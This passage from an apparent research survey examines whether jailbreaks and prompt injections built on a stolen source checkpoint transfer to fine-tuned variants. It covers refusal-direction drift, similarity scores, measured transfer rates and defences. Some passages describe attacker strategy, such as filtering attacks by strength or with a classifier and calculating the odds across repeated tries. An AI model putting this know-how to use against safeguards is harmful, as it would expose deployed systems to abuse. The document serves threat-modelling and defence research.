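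The refusal direction drifted in all three models, most of all during the first of ten passes through the data. The drift grew with depth in the Llama models and was largest in the middle layers in Qwen. The data contained nothing meant to weaken safety, yet attacks on the tuned models became much more successful. Averaged over two sets of plain harmful requests and four jailbreak methods, the success rate on Llama 2 rose from 6% to 61%. Any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, which may exaggerate the rate, but a separate judge model also rated the replies more harmful, at an average of 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, up from 1.2 before tuning.

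Fine-tuning raised the judge's average harmfulness score for Llama 2 from 1.03 to 2.02 on one set of plain harmful requests, and from 1.01 to 4.29 on one set of ready-made jailbreaks. After ordinary fine-tuning, a model seems to still refuse many plain harmful requests but lose much of its resistance to jailbreaks. A developer who tested only plain requests would underestimate the change.

To test whether the drift causes the damage, Du, Fan and colleagues added a penalty to the training:

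total loss = task loss + α × |current score − original score|

The scores are measured on the training examples along the original refusal direction and summed over all layers and over the words of each answer. The number α sets how strictly training holds these scores in place. A strict penalty throughout training made the model learn the task less well, so the main version is strict only at the start, when the scores drift fastest. The researchers also tried adding 1,000 safety examples to the data. The table gives average attack success.

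| Chat model | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | With early penalty | With early penalty and safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 61% | 20% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 71% | 38% | 9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 19% | 69% | 34% | 18% |

The penalty reduced both the drift and the attack success without lowering accuracy on the reasoning task. Llama 2 answered 67% of the test questions correctly with both measures and 66% after ordinary tuning. The drop in both drift and attack success supports the claim that drift is one cause of the lost safety. It doesn't show that drift is the main cause, because a penalty on activations in every layer also restrains other changes. Safety examples alone reduced attack success on Llama 2 from 61% to 35%, and a milder penalty applied throughout training reduced it on Llama 3 only from 71% to 63%.

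Some of the drift in the refusal direction may come from measurement, which would help explain why the source's direction outperformed the new one on the medical Llama variant. When a variant separates harmful and harmless requests less clearly, the difference between their averages shrinks, and other differences between the two sets make up more of it. The recalculated direction can then differ from the original even if the model still refuses mainly along the original. The penalty experiment is consistent with this, since holding scores steady along the original direction preserved much of the models' safety. A low cosine similarity between the source's and variant's directions is therefore weak evidence that the variant has a new refusal mechanism.

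Fine-tuning on harmful material damages the refusal mechanism more, and faster. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned chat models on only ten harmful examples. They treated refusal as a small group of directions instead of one, and recalculated the group during training. They compared it with the original group using a drift score, which is 0 when the two span the same space and 1 when they are at right angles. In Llama 3.1 8B, the drift rose steadily and harmful requests activated the original group less and less. After fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B succeeded 68% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and test set.

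The replies from those damaged models still scored 0.87 to 0.89 out of 1 for awareness that the request was harmful. The models had apparently kept much of their ability to recognise harm but lost their tendency to refuse. This pattern fits the proposed split between detecting harm and refusing, although scores based on the wording of replies cannot show which internal direction is responsible for recognising harm.

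Asif and Amiri protect the model by penalising changes that fall within the original group of refusal directions and leaving training free to change everything else. Attack success stayed at 3% or less on the same two models. The protection lowered accuracy on a mathematics test. For Llama, it was 67%, compared with 76% with the unprotected adapter. Both methods of preventing drift require the developer to know the source's refusal direction and to apply the protection during fine-tuning. A business that tunes a model through a provider's service may be unable to do either.

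Safety training can also make refusal depend less on any one direction. Coalson and Hong did this in rounds, each time finding the direction the model currently relied on to refuse, then training the model to refuse without that direction or any found earlier. The finished models had several independent refusal directions, which jailbreaks could not fully suppress, and six jailbreak methods succeeded 1.6% of the time on average. Drift in one of these directions might do less harm to such a model, but a model that resists jailbreaks may not resist further fine-tuning.

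### Reasoning and tool use

Most of these measurements read the activations at the end of the prompt, where an ordinary chat model's refusal decision is often already fixed. Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, so their refusal decision may come later. The drift experiments of Du, Fan and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of reasoning training. In a separate run, tuning Llama 2 on school-level mathematics problems raised average attack success from 6% to 51%, so learning to reason through problems can weaken refusal. However, that run used supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. Reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to train reasoning models, might move the refusal decision into the reasoning, where a direction measured at the end of the prompt would miss it.

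Tools cause a similar problem, because an agent can do harm through an action without writing a harmful answer. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) examines models that refuse a request in conversation but carry it out when they have tools. In every model, a low score along the refusal direction predicted an unsafe tool call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores lower than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 would be no better than chance.

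The direction predicted refusals much more consistently than it controlled them. When the researchers erased it and gave the models harmful requests without tools, refusals fell in Command-R and, to a lesser extent, in Mistral and Llama. Refusals rose in Qwen and Gemma, although Arditi and colleagues had found that erasing the direction disabled refusal in the Qwen and Gemma models they tested in 2024. Adding the direction made Qwen and Llama refuse harmless requests but had no effect on Mistral or Gemma. The researchers conclude that the direction explains only part of what the models do with tools, and suggest the rest may involve further directions, other layers or positions, or mechanisms that no single direction can describe.

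## Whether similar representations mean shared weaknesses

Finding a refusal direction takes harmful requests, a suitable layer and some trial and error. Representational similarity is a cruder measurement that compares two models' full activations at a layer and gives one number. If that number predicted how well attacks transfer, a developer could estimate the danger from a stolen checkpoint without running any attacks.

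### Two similarity scores

Angell and colleagues use mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. They give two models the same 10,000 harmless instructions and record the activations at the last token of each, four fifths of the way through the layers. For every instruction, they list the 100 others whose activations lie closest to it. Write *G* for the set of all pairs of an instruction and one of its neighbours in the first model, and *G*′ for the same set in the second:

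overlap = |*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|

The score is 1 if every instruction has the same neighbours in both models and 0 if none of the neighbours match. Two models that agree on half of the neighbours score one third, and a score of 0.5 means they agree on two thirds.

Wertheizer and colleagues mainly use linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables. For each model, researchers subtract the average activations and then take the dot product of the activations for every pair of prompts *i* and *j*. This gives a table *K* for the first model and a table *L* for the second:

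CKA = Σ *K*(*i*, *j*)*L*(*i*, *j*) / √(Σ *K*(*i*, *j*)² × Σ *L*(*i*, *j*)²)

CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, so it is 1 when they match up to a constant factor. Because the tables have one row per prompt, CKA can compare models whose activations differ in length.

Rotating all of a model's activations, multiplying them by one number or adding the same shift to each changes neither score. The overlap also ignores how far apart the neighbours are. Ignoring rotation makes sense for text jailbreaks but not for attacks on the activations themselves, as the proof by Gupta and colleagues implies. When Gupta and colleagues optimised attacks in the numerical form that words take inside a model, attacks from one model almost always failed on others with activation vectors of the same length. A thief cannot submit such attacks to an ordinary text service.

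Ignoring constant shifts is a bigger problem here, because both scores would miss the near-uniform shift that light task tuning adds, even if that shift changed how often the model refuses.

### What a near-perfect score can hide

Imagine a layer whose activations vary equally along 100 directions, one of which is the refusal direction. Someone now erases that direction and leaves the other 99 alone. If each direction has a variance of 1, then Σ*K*² is 100, while Σ*KL* and Σ*L*² are both 99:

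CKA = 99 / √(100 × 99) = √0.99 ≈ 0.995

Since erasing this direction largely switches off refusal, a model could score 0.995 against its source and have lost nearly all of its refusals.

The drop in CKA is even smaller if the refusal direction varies less than the others. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that CKA depends on the square of the variance of the direction that changes. In the example, a refusal direction with half the variance of the others would lower CKA by about 0.0013 instead of 0.005.

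Changing a dominant direction, by contrast, can lower CKA sharply. *Geometric Stability* (2026) tested artificial activations in which a few directions held most of the variance. Removing the strongest direction, which held about 60% of the variance, cut CKA from 1 to 0.273. CKA is therefore very sensitive to a model's largest directions and nearly insensitive to its small ones.

How much representations vary along the refusal direction depends on the prompts. They may vary a lot in a mixed set, because harmful and harmless requests lie at opposite ends of that direction. In a set of only harmful or only harmless requests, most have similar scores along it, so little is left after CKA subtracts the average. Wertheizer and colleagues calculated CKA on harmful prompts alone, and Angell and colleagues deliberately used harmless ones to keep their score independent of refusal. Neither choice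 gives a good test of whether two models separate harmful from harmless requests in the same way.

This insensitivity also shows up in real models. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, one at a time, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA showed a bigger difference than it finds between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the activations to tell positive from negative film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would score 50%). By the same test, an older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, detected the change after about 85% of the directions were gone and accuracy had fallen to 70%.

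CKA can also understate how similarly two models behave. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers altered a model's activations to produce CKA scores chosen in advance while barely changing its behaviour.

An average can also hide uneven results. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained linear maps that translate one model's activations into those of a larger model in the same family. They used these maps to transfer, from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, directions that make a model answer in a particular language. For some languages the transferred direction worked about as well as the larger model's own, and for others it hardly worked, with few cases in between. A refusal direction could transfer well or hardly at all.

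### Evidence that similarity goes with transfer

Angell and colleagues compared 20 chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion weights. They gave each model 10,329 jailbreak inputs (33 known strategies applied to 313 harmful requests) and collected ten replies to each. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a model by the average score of the replies, and counted the jailbreak as successful if at least one reply scored 0.5 or higher.

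They measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicts its success on another, using the AUC. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails on the target. They calculated it with each model as the source and averaged the two results.

Across the 380 pairs of models, no highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights, but only six of the 20 models are that large. The count of 380 includes each pair twice, since 20 models form 190 pairs and both the similarity score and the averaged AUC are the same in either order.

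AUC measures how well attacks are ranked, not how many succeed. It would be close to 1 even if only 20 of the 10,329 inputs worked on a well-defended target, provided those were the 20 strongest on the source. Angell and colleagues' result therefore means that a thief with a similar model knows which attacks to try first. Counting the best of ten replies also favours the attacker. For nearly one input in five, the best and worst of the ten scores were a point apart, so a single attempt on a live service would fail more often than these figures suggest.

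A correlation leaves open whether similarity causes transfer. The best evidence that it does comes from the experiment in which Angell and colleagues trained one model (the student) on another's replies (the teacher's) to harmless requests. They ran it on three pairs, each from two different families:

- Llama 3.1 8B taught Qwen 2.5 7B.
- Qwen 2.5 7B taught Llama 3.2 3B.
- Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B.

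Each student made one training pass through the teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. In the third pair, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models shared about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from about 44. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. This was true for both the fixed set of inputs and new attacks optimised against the student, even though the training didn't use the teacher's replies to harmful requests.

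The experiment shows that training one model to imitate another makes attacks transfer better. It provides weaker evidence that similar activations are the reason, because the student also learned to answer like the teacher. Training a comparison student on a third model's replies would help settle the question. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. They acknowledge that they tested only three pairs, with one pass and one training setting.

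The method may also be of little use to someone who has stolen the source checkpoint. When Angell and colleagues trained a model on the replies of a larger one from the same family, such as Llama 3 3B on replies from the 8B model, the overlap hardly changed. The source checkpoint is much more closely related to the deployed model than those two models are to each other.

### Within families and across them

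Wertheizer and colleagues, whose AnchorRep adapter lowers CKA by design, measured transfer as a plain success rate. They ran an automated attack on each source model for 100 harmful requests and tried the resulting attacks on the other models. They compared transfer with CKA for 13 models in three families, one built around Mistral, one around Llama and one around the Chinese models Qwen and Yi. Within families, the rank correlation between CKA and transfer was +0.91. Across families it was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to show less transfer. Three other similarity measures gave correlations of +0.57 to +0.74 within families and −0.30 to −0.69 across them.

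Most of the +0.91 correlation may only reflect that Mistral models are both very alike and easy to attack. Of the 26 pairs within families, 15 are Mistral pairs, all with almost perfect CKA. Averaged over both directions, attacks transferred between the models in these pairs at rates of about 30% to 75%, compared with at most 19% in the other 11 pairs. If the Mistral pairs are also the 15 most similar, as their scores make likely, this difference between families would by itself give a rank correlation of about 0.73.

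The same fact probably explains the negative correlation. Mistral models have little in common with the Llama family but are vulnerable to attacks developed on almost any model, which raises the transfer rate of dissimilar pairs. The Llama and Chinese models resemble each other despite belonging to different families, but they are harder to attack.

Models with no common origin can also have similar representations. Microsoft's Phi-2 and the Chinese model Baichuan2 are not derived from Llama, yet both have a CKA of 0.92 to 0.93 with the Llama models. Wertheizer and colleagues therefore counted them as Llama relatives, Baichuan2 in the correlations above and Phi-2 only in a separate chart. In the full results, attacks developed on either Llama 2 or Phi-2 never succeeded on the other, so a high similarity score does not guarantee that attacks will transfer. This does not contradict Angell and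 colleagues, who used a different similarity score and measured how attacks rank rather than how many succeed.

### A symmetric score and a one-way effect

Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, but attacks can transfer well one way and badly the other. In the clearest case, attacks developed on Hermes-2, a member of the Mistral family, succeeded 58% of the time on Zephyr and 75% on NeuralChat, two of its close relatives. Attacks developed on Zephyr and NeuralChat succeeded on Hermes-2 only 11% and 13% of the time, respectively.

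The similarity score is the same in both directions, so a prediction based on it alone cannot match both results. For Hermes-2 and Zephyr, the best single prediction is the midpoint, 34.5%, which is off by more than 23 percentage points in each direction. For Hermes-2 and NeuralChat, the midpoint is 44%, which is off by 31 points in each direction.

The full transfer rates published by Wertheizer and colleagues suggest where the asymmetry comes from. The table shows their average for each Mistral-family target, excluding one missing result.

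| Target | Attacks developed on the target itself | Average from its six Mistral relatives | Average from 12 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralChat | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| OpenChat | 77% | 49% | 42% |
| Starling | 75% | 54% | 44% |
| Mistral | 69% | 34% | 27% |
| Zephyr | 65% | 57% | 56% |
| Solar | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| Hermes-2 | 9% | 13% | 13% |

Hermes-2 resists attacks developed on every model, including Hermes-2 itself, while NeuralChat is vulnerable to nearly all of them. On average, an attack's success rate was only about four percentage points higher when it was developed on a related model, whereas the choice of target changed the rate by up to 60 points. NeuralChat may answer many harmful requests without any attack, and these rates would count those answers as successful attacks.

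One pair in the table, OpenChat and Starling, supports the inheritance view much better. The two models are almost indistinguishable on the similarity measures. Attacks developed on Starling succeeded on OpenChat 73% of the time, close to the 77% for OpenChat's own attacks, and attacks developed on OpenChat succeeded on Starling 78% of the time. Attacks from other models never succeeded more than 58% of the time on either. Extreme similarity may therefore help attacks transfer even though the ordinary similarity between related models does not, and a lightly tuned variant is probably about as close to its source as these two models are to each other.

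Wertheizer and colleagues left Hermes-2 out of their correlations because, they said, its asymmetry only adds noise. With it included, the correlation within families is +0.78 over 32 pairs. This figure is fairer because they kept other asymmetric pairs. For example, Solar's attacks succeeded on NeuralChat 74% of the time, while NeuralChat's succeeded on Solar 18% of the time. Removing the model that fits the hypothesis worst also makes the hypothesis look better supported than it is.

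In the theft case, attacks go only from the stolen checkpoint to the deployed model, so the direction of transfer matters a great deal. If fine-tuning weakened the deployed model's refusals, attacks built on the stolen checkpoint should work better on the deployed model than attacks built on the deployed model would work on the checkpoint. If the developer added safety training, the reverse should hold. Both research groups averaged over the two directions, and that average could be the same in both cases.

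### Shared ancestry

High similarity usually means that two models share something in their history, such as training data or an ancestor. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested which of these matters for jailbreaks. They started from 75 small pretrained models with a billion weights each, three trained separately on each of 25 collections of pretraining data. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, to produce 150 chat models. Each chat model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

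For each pair of models, they correlated the two models' rates of failing to refuse each prompt, correcting for the noise from estimating each rate with 20 samples.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, in separate training runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Two chat models built on one pretrained model broke on nearly the same jailbreaks, while separate runs on identical data differed almost as much as runs on different data. This ranking held for all 25 data collections. Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run from its original random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The way graphics chips do arithmetic still caused slight differences, and the models from the repeated runs correlated with the original run's at only about 0.84, so the similarity depends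 on descent from the same run, not just on the same data and seed.

Whether two models come from the same pretrained model affects which attacks an attacker would choose. The most successful of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most successful on its counterpart in 67% of pairs that shared a pretrained model, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. Even when the pair shared a pretrained model, only 75% of the prompts that got past one model at least nine times in ten did so on the counterpart as well, compared with 61% across separate runs.

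Ding and colleagues at first counted it in a similarity score's favor if it rated models from two training runs on the same data as alike, and CKA did well by that standard. But such models have noticeably different weaknesses, so a score that misses the differences between them is a poor guide to whether the same jailbreaks will work on both.

The study used small models. Its jailbreak prompts came from public collections, so it does not test attacks optimised on a particular model. The automated judge counted many refusals as compliance, and correcting for its errors lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%. On a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, models sharing a pretrained model still agreed more closely than models from separate runs. The most important limitation for stolen checkpoints is that the paired models had the same safety training in a different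 order, whereas a deployed variant has usually had additional training on new data.

### What similarity can tell a developer about one variant

A lightly tuned variant will almost always score close to 1 against its source, so the score mostly confirms a relationship the developer already knows about. Developers cannot use it to rank variants by risk, because a variant with weakened refusals and one with extra safety training might both score 0.99, even though the stolen checkpoint's attacks could work much better on the first. A low score would show that the variant has changed a lot, but not that it is safe, since some dissimilar models in the study by Angell and colleagues still shared weaknesses.

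More specific measurements are more useful. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on the work on refusal directions and links the transfer of one kind of automated attack to particular features of the activations. Tan and colleagues predict transfer for each attack separately. For variants of Llama 2 7B, their classifier was right around 75% of the time or more, using any layer from about the fifteenth onward. How good that accuracy is depends on what share of the jailbreaks transfer.

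Chang and colleagues could also match a chat model to its counterpart from the same pretraining run, out of 75 runs, by comparing their non-refusal rates on each prompt. The match was right every time with the full set of prompts and 98% of the time with a random 50. An outsider might use these rates to check whether a deployed model descends from a checkpoint they hold, although Chang and colleagues did not test the method on models with different fine-tuning. Fifty prompts with 20 replies each would also mean sending a thousand suspicious requests to a service that keeps records. The developer has both models, so it can run the same attacks on the source checkpoint and the variant and count how many carry over.

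## How often attacks on a source checkpoint work on its variants

Researchers can test attack transfer directly by counting how many attacks developed on a source checkpoint still succeed on a variant. The result depends partly on which attacks they include.

### Two ways to count

The transfer success rate, which Tan and colleagues use, includes every attack attempted. For *N* attacks, let *s*(*i*) be 1 if attack *i* succeeds on the source checkpoint and 0 if it fails, and let *v*(*i*) record the same for the variant:

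transfer success rate = (1/*N*) Σ *s*(*i*)*v*(*i*)

Each product is 1 only if the attack works on both models. Other studies discard the attacks that failed on the source before they begin counting. They measure what could be called the carry-over rate:

carry-over rate = Σ *s*(*i*)*v*(*i*) / Σ *s*(*i*)

Suppose 60 of 100 attacks work on the source, and 24 of those 60 also work on the variant. The transfer success rate is 24% (24 of 100) and the carry-over rate is 40% (24 of 60). The carry-over rate matters more to a thief, who can test every attack on the stolen copy and discard the ones that fail.

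Both rates leave out attacks that fail on the source but work on the variant. Such attacks could be common if fine-tuning has weakened the variant's refusals, as it did in the drift experiments of Du, Fan and colleagues.

### Attacks from the right source

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned each of eight chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, separately on five datasets. Two datasets covered general instructions, two covered programming and one covered school mathematics. Each run made a single pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples. They then used a standard automated search to develop an attack on each source model for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried the attacks on that model's five variants. Without an attack, the sources and variants complied with almost none of the requests, so nearly all the successes were due to the attacks.

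The third column of the table is an average over the five variants. The fourth is the third divided by the second, assuming that both published figures describe the same attacks. The last column shows how often the same search succeeded when Tan and colleagues ran it directly on the variants.

| Source model | Success on the source | Transfer success rate | Carry-over rate | Success when developed on the variant |
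|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 24% | 54% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 9% | 39% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 12% | 36% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 18% | 37% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 30% | 56% | 59% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 24% | 38% | 65% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 72% | 40% | 55% | 70% |

The search worked about as well on the variants as on their sources, so fine-tuning had not made the models noticeably harder to attack. But about half or more of the attacks that worked on a source failed on its variants. This supports the fragility view that attacks found by search fit the exact weights of one model. Transfer success rates were similar on two other sets of harmful requests, at 12% to 41% and 8% to 40%.

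Tan and colleagues also report that attacks developed on a variant's own source transferred better than attacks developed on unrelated models in every setting they tried. For example, attacks developed jointly on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, another model descended from Llama 2, had a transfer success rate of 40% on variants of Llama 2 7B and between 1% and 22% on variants of the other seven models. The rate was lowest for variants of Llama 2 13B, which belongs to the same family as Llama 2 7B but has separately trained weights. A thief therefore gains much more from the actual source checkpoint than from another model in the same family.

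A search designed to find attacks that transfer did much better than the standard search, with average transfer success rates of 63% to 89%. It also depended less on having the right source model. Its attacks often succeeded more than 60% of the time on variants of unrelated models, and those developed on Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's variants than on Qwen's own. Attacks therefore usually transfer better from a matched source, but not always.

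When Tan and colleagues also let the attacker query the deployed model, the transfer-aimed search's success rate on the five Llama 2 7B variants rose from 66–78% to 75–85%. Two published attacks that used queries but no source checkpoint succeeded at most 5% of the time on the same variants. Llama 2 resists those two attacks unusually well, so having the source checkpoint might help less with other models.

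### Which modifications lower the success rate

Companies also change models in ways other than ordinary fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues tested several of these changes, but only with the transfer-aimed search and only on models tuned on one set of general instructions. The table shows averages over the eight source models, and its last column gives the smallest and largest differences from ordinary fine-tuning among those models.

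| How the deployed model was made | Average transfer success rate | Difference from ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 16-bit weights | 75.1% | – |
| Low-rank adapter instead | 77.0% | 0 to +4 points |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback added | 66.9% | −13 to −5 points |
| Watermarking added | 75.9% | −2 to +3 points |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 76.3% | −3 to +6 points |
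| Weights stored in 4 bits | 73.5% | −5 to +1 points |

Only reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the rate for all eight models. In this method, a model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. The drop was modest, and two thirds of the attacks still worked on both the source and its variant. Tan and colleagues used an off-the-shelf scoring model, so a developer who rewarded refusals more deliberately might get a larger drop.

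The other differences are too small to interpret, because with 100 requests per model, a true rate of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points. Watermarking unsurprisingly made no difference, since it only biases word choice so that a detector can recognise the text later. The adapters were also very small, at about 0.06% of the model's weights.

The result was also stable when Tan and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for Llama 2 7B. Fine-tuning that model on difficult reasoning problems gave a transfer success rate of 65%, close to the 66% to 78% for the five main variants.

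The content of the fine-tuning data can make a much larger difference. *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) studied Laya, a small open model that chooses among listed options and writes no text. The attacks added fixed sentences to the input to steer the model toward the attacker's option. On items it otherwise answered correctly, the released model chose that option 56% of the time, averaged over five families of such sentences. The rate was 31% for a variant fine-tuned on 2,818 examples, 109 of which contained similar steering attempts, and 3% for another variant trained on a further 761 examples with such attempts.

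Khan and P also tried attacks that disguise the characters of a text without adding any instruction. One family of these attacks made the released model lose 36% of its correct answers and the most heavily trained variant lose 35%. The extra training had almost removed the weakness to added instructions but left this one nearly unchanged. The attack sentences were written by hand, not found by searching against the released model, so the experiment shows which weaknesses the models share but doesn't test whether attacks found by search transfer.

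### Predicting which attacks carry over

Tan and colleagues' classifier uses the source model's activations to predict whether an attack will transfer, with about 75% accuracy for variants of Llama 2 7B. It worked about as well on the variant fine-tuned on mathematics, although none of the variants used to train the classifier had been.

However, if only 24% of the attacks in the test transfer, a classifier that always predicts failure is right 76% of the time. Tan and colleagues balanced successes and failures when they tested a companion classifier, which predicts whether an attack works on the source. If they did the same here, guessing would score 50%, and 75% accuracy would be a real improvement.

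In that case the classifier would be useful to a thief. Suppose that 24 of 100 attacks would transfer, and that the classifier correctly identifies three quarters of those that transfer and three quarters of those that don't. It would select 18 of the 24 that transfer and 19 of the 76 that don't. About half of the selected attacks would then work on the deployed model, twice the rate among all 100. A simpler method, without a classifier, is to select the attacks that work most strongly on the source, since Angell and colleagues found that this strength predicts transfer.

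### Transfer within a model family

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested prompt injections, which hijack AI agents, on models that are related but not as source and variant. The researchers developed the attacks on Qwen3 4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, and ran them unchanged on seven other models. The agents worked in simulated e-mail, banking, travel and messaging systems. A program checked whether the harmful action had taken place, so the results did not depend on a model's judgement.

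The test used 20 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The researchers kept only attacks that had worked on the source at least once. Some attacks were developed for a single pair and others for many at once.

| Model attacked | Attacks developed for one combination | Attacks developed for many |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the source) | 61% | 48% |
| Qwen3 32B | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24% | 30% |
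| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 22% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Within the Qwen family, attacks developed for one combination kept 35% to 40% of their success rate on the source, while those developed for many combinations kept 47% to 76%. An attack that has to work in many situations may rely less on details specific to one model.

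The carry-over rates in Tan and colleagues' experiment, 36% to 56%, are not clearly higher than between Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 4B, even though a fine-tuned variant is much closer to its source than those two models are to each other. The two studies attack different behaviour and count success differently, so we can learn little from comparing them about how much closeness helps attacks carry over.

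The attacks succeeded in only 61% of runs on Qwen3 4B itself, although all of them had worked on it before. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing at a larger scale in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Many failed on the model they had originally worked on, although at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models.

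Models usually choose their words partly at random, so an attack that works on the source may fail on the variant by chance. This probably explains much of the apparent drop in success. Suppose each attack in a set succeeds in half of its runs on the source and a quarter of its runs on the variant. Fine-tuning has halved the success rate, but if researchers take the attacks that worked once on the source and run each once on the variant, about three quarters will fail. Researchers need to rerun the attacks on the source as well to separate the effect of fine-tuning from chance.

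### Why partial transfer is enough

Suppose a thief prepares five attacks for the same harmful request, each with a 24% chance of working on the deployed model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.76⁵ ≈ 75%

An attacker can improve the odds further by first testing attacks on the stolen copy and keeping those that work. In the example with 60 successes on the source, 24 of those attacks also work on the variant, so an attack that works on the source has a 40% chance of transferring. With five such attacks, if their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one transfers is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

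Attempts on the same request are unlikely to be independent, however. For example, each attack might work on the deployed model 80% of the time for 30% of requests, and never for the other 70%. The average success rate is still 24% (0.3 × 0.8), but at least one of five attempts now succeeds on only about 30% of requests. If all five attacks always succeed or fail together, that chance stays at 24%.

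Attacks with similar average success rates can differ in how many requests they work on. In the prompt-injection study, two versions of an attack that could query GPT-5 directly had average success rates of 4.5% and 4.7%. Over four separate attempts, one version succeeded at least once on about 14% of the task combinations and the other on 30%, because the first version's successes were concentrated on fewer combinations. Neither version was a transfer attack, but transfer success rates also average over requests, so they can hide the same kind of difference.

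Each failed attempt on a live service may also alert the developer. But if 24% of attempts work, many thieves would still succeed within a few tries, long before the volume of requests looked unusual.

### Successive versions of one product

Tests on successive versions of a product come closer to a real deployment. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a Google test using 1,799 prompts that contained attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had adversarially trained (fine-tuned on examples of attacks). The prompts involved tools that did not appear in that training, so the improvement extended beyond the cases Google had trained on.

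The fall from 92% to 18% reflects adversarial training and every other difference between the two versions, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. Outsiders also can't tell whether Gemini 2.5 was trained from Gemini 2.0's weights.

Dziemian and colleagues found a similar drop one version later. Of their 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because the set included attacks chosen for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini 3 Pro had not taken part in the competition. This selection cannot explain the whole gap, because the set included at most nine attacks per model for each of 41 scenarios, or 369 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without 369 successful attacks, about 36% of the rest would still have worked on that model.

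Schaeffer and colleagues tested checkpoints known to share a line of training. They developed an image attack on a vision-language model, which reads images and text, when the model had completed one pass through its training data. A judge model scored that checkpoint's replies to the attack at about 87.5% for harmful helpfulness. After the model had trained for two more passes, replies to the same attack scored about 40%, compared with roughly 30% without an attack. About a sixth of the attack's effect above that baseline remained.

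A similar attack succeeded 40% to 60% of the time on three models that started from identical weights but trained on additional data, compared with about 15% for an unoptimised image. More training of the same kind can therefore weaken an image attack as much as extra data from new sources.

Image attacks seem to transfer especially poorly to fine-tuned variants, but they can be made to transfer better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Simulated Ensemble Attack* that ordinary image attacks on Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, rarely worked on its fine-tuned variants. Their method, designed for transfer, succeeded more than 86.5% of the time, even on variants fine-tuned to be safer. It also altered the text sent with the image, so the image alone doesn't explain its success. They counted an attack as successful if the reply opened with the intended words of agreement and contained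 no stock refusal phrase, which is weaker evidence of harm than a judgement of the whole reply. On a separate test of toxic language, the rate was close to 50%.

Text attacks transferred better than image attacks between vision-language models. Gupta and colleagues attacked 16 of these models using text alone, and some attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time on models they weren't developed on. There was some sign that attacks transferred better when the two models contained the same language model. For a thief who plans to send text, Tan and colleagues' results are therefore a better guide than the steep decline seen with image attacks.

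### How far the experiments resemble a theft

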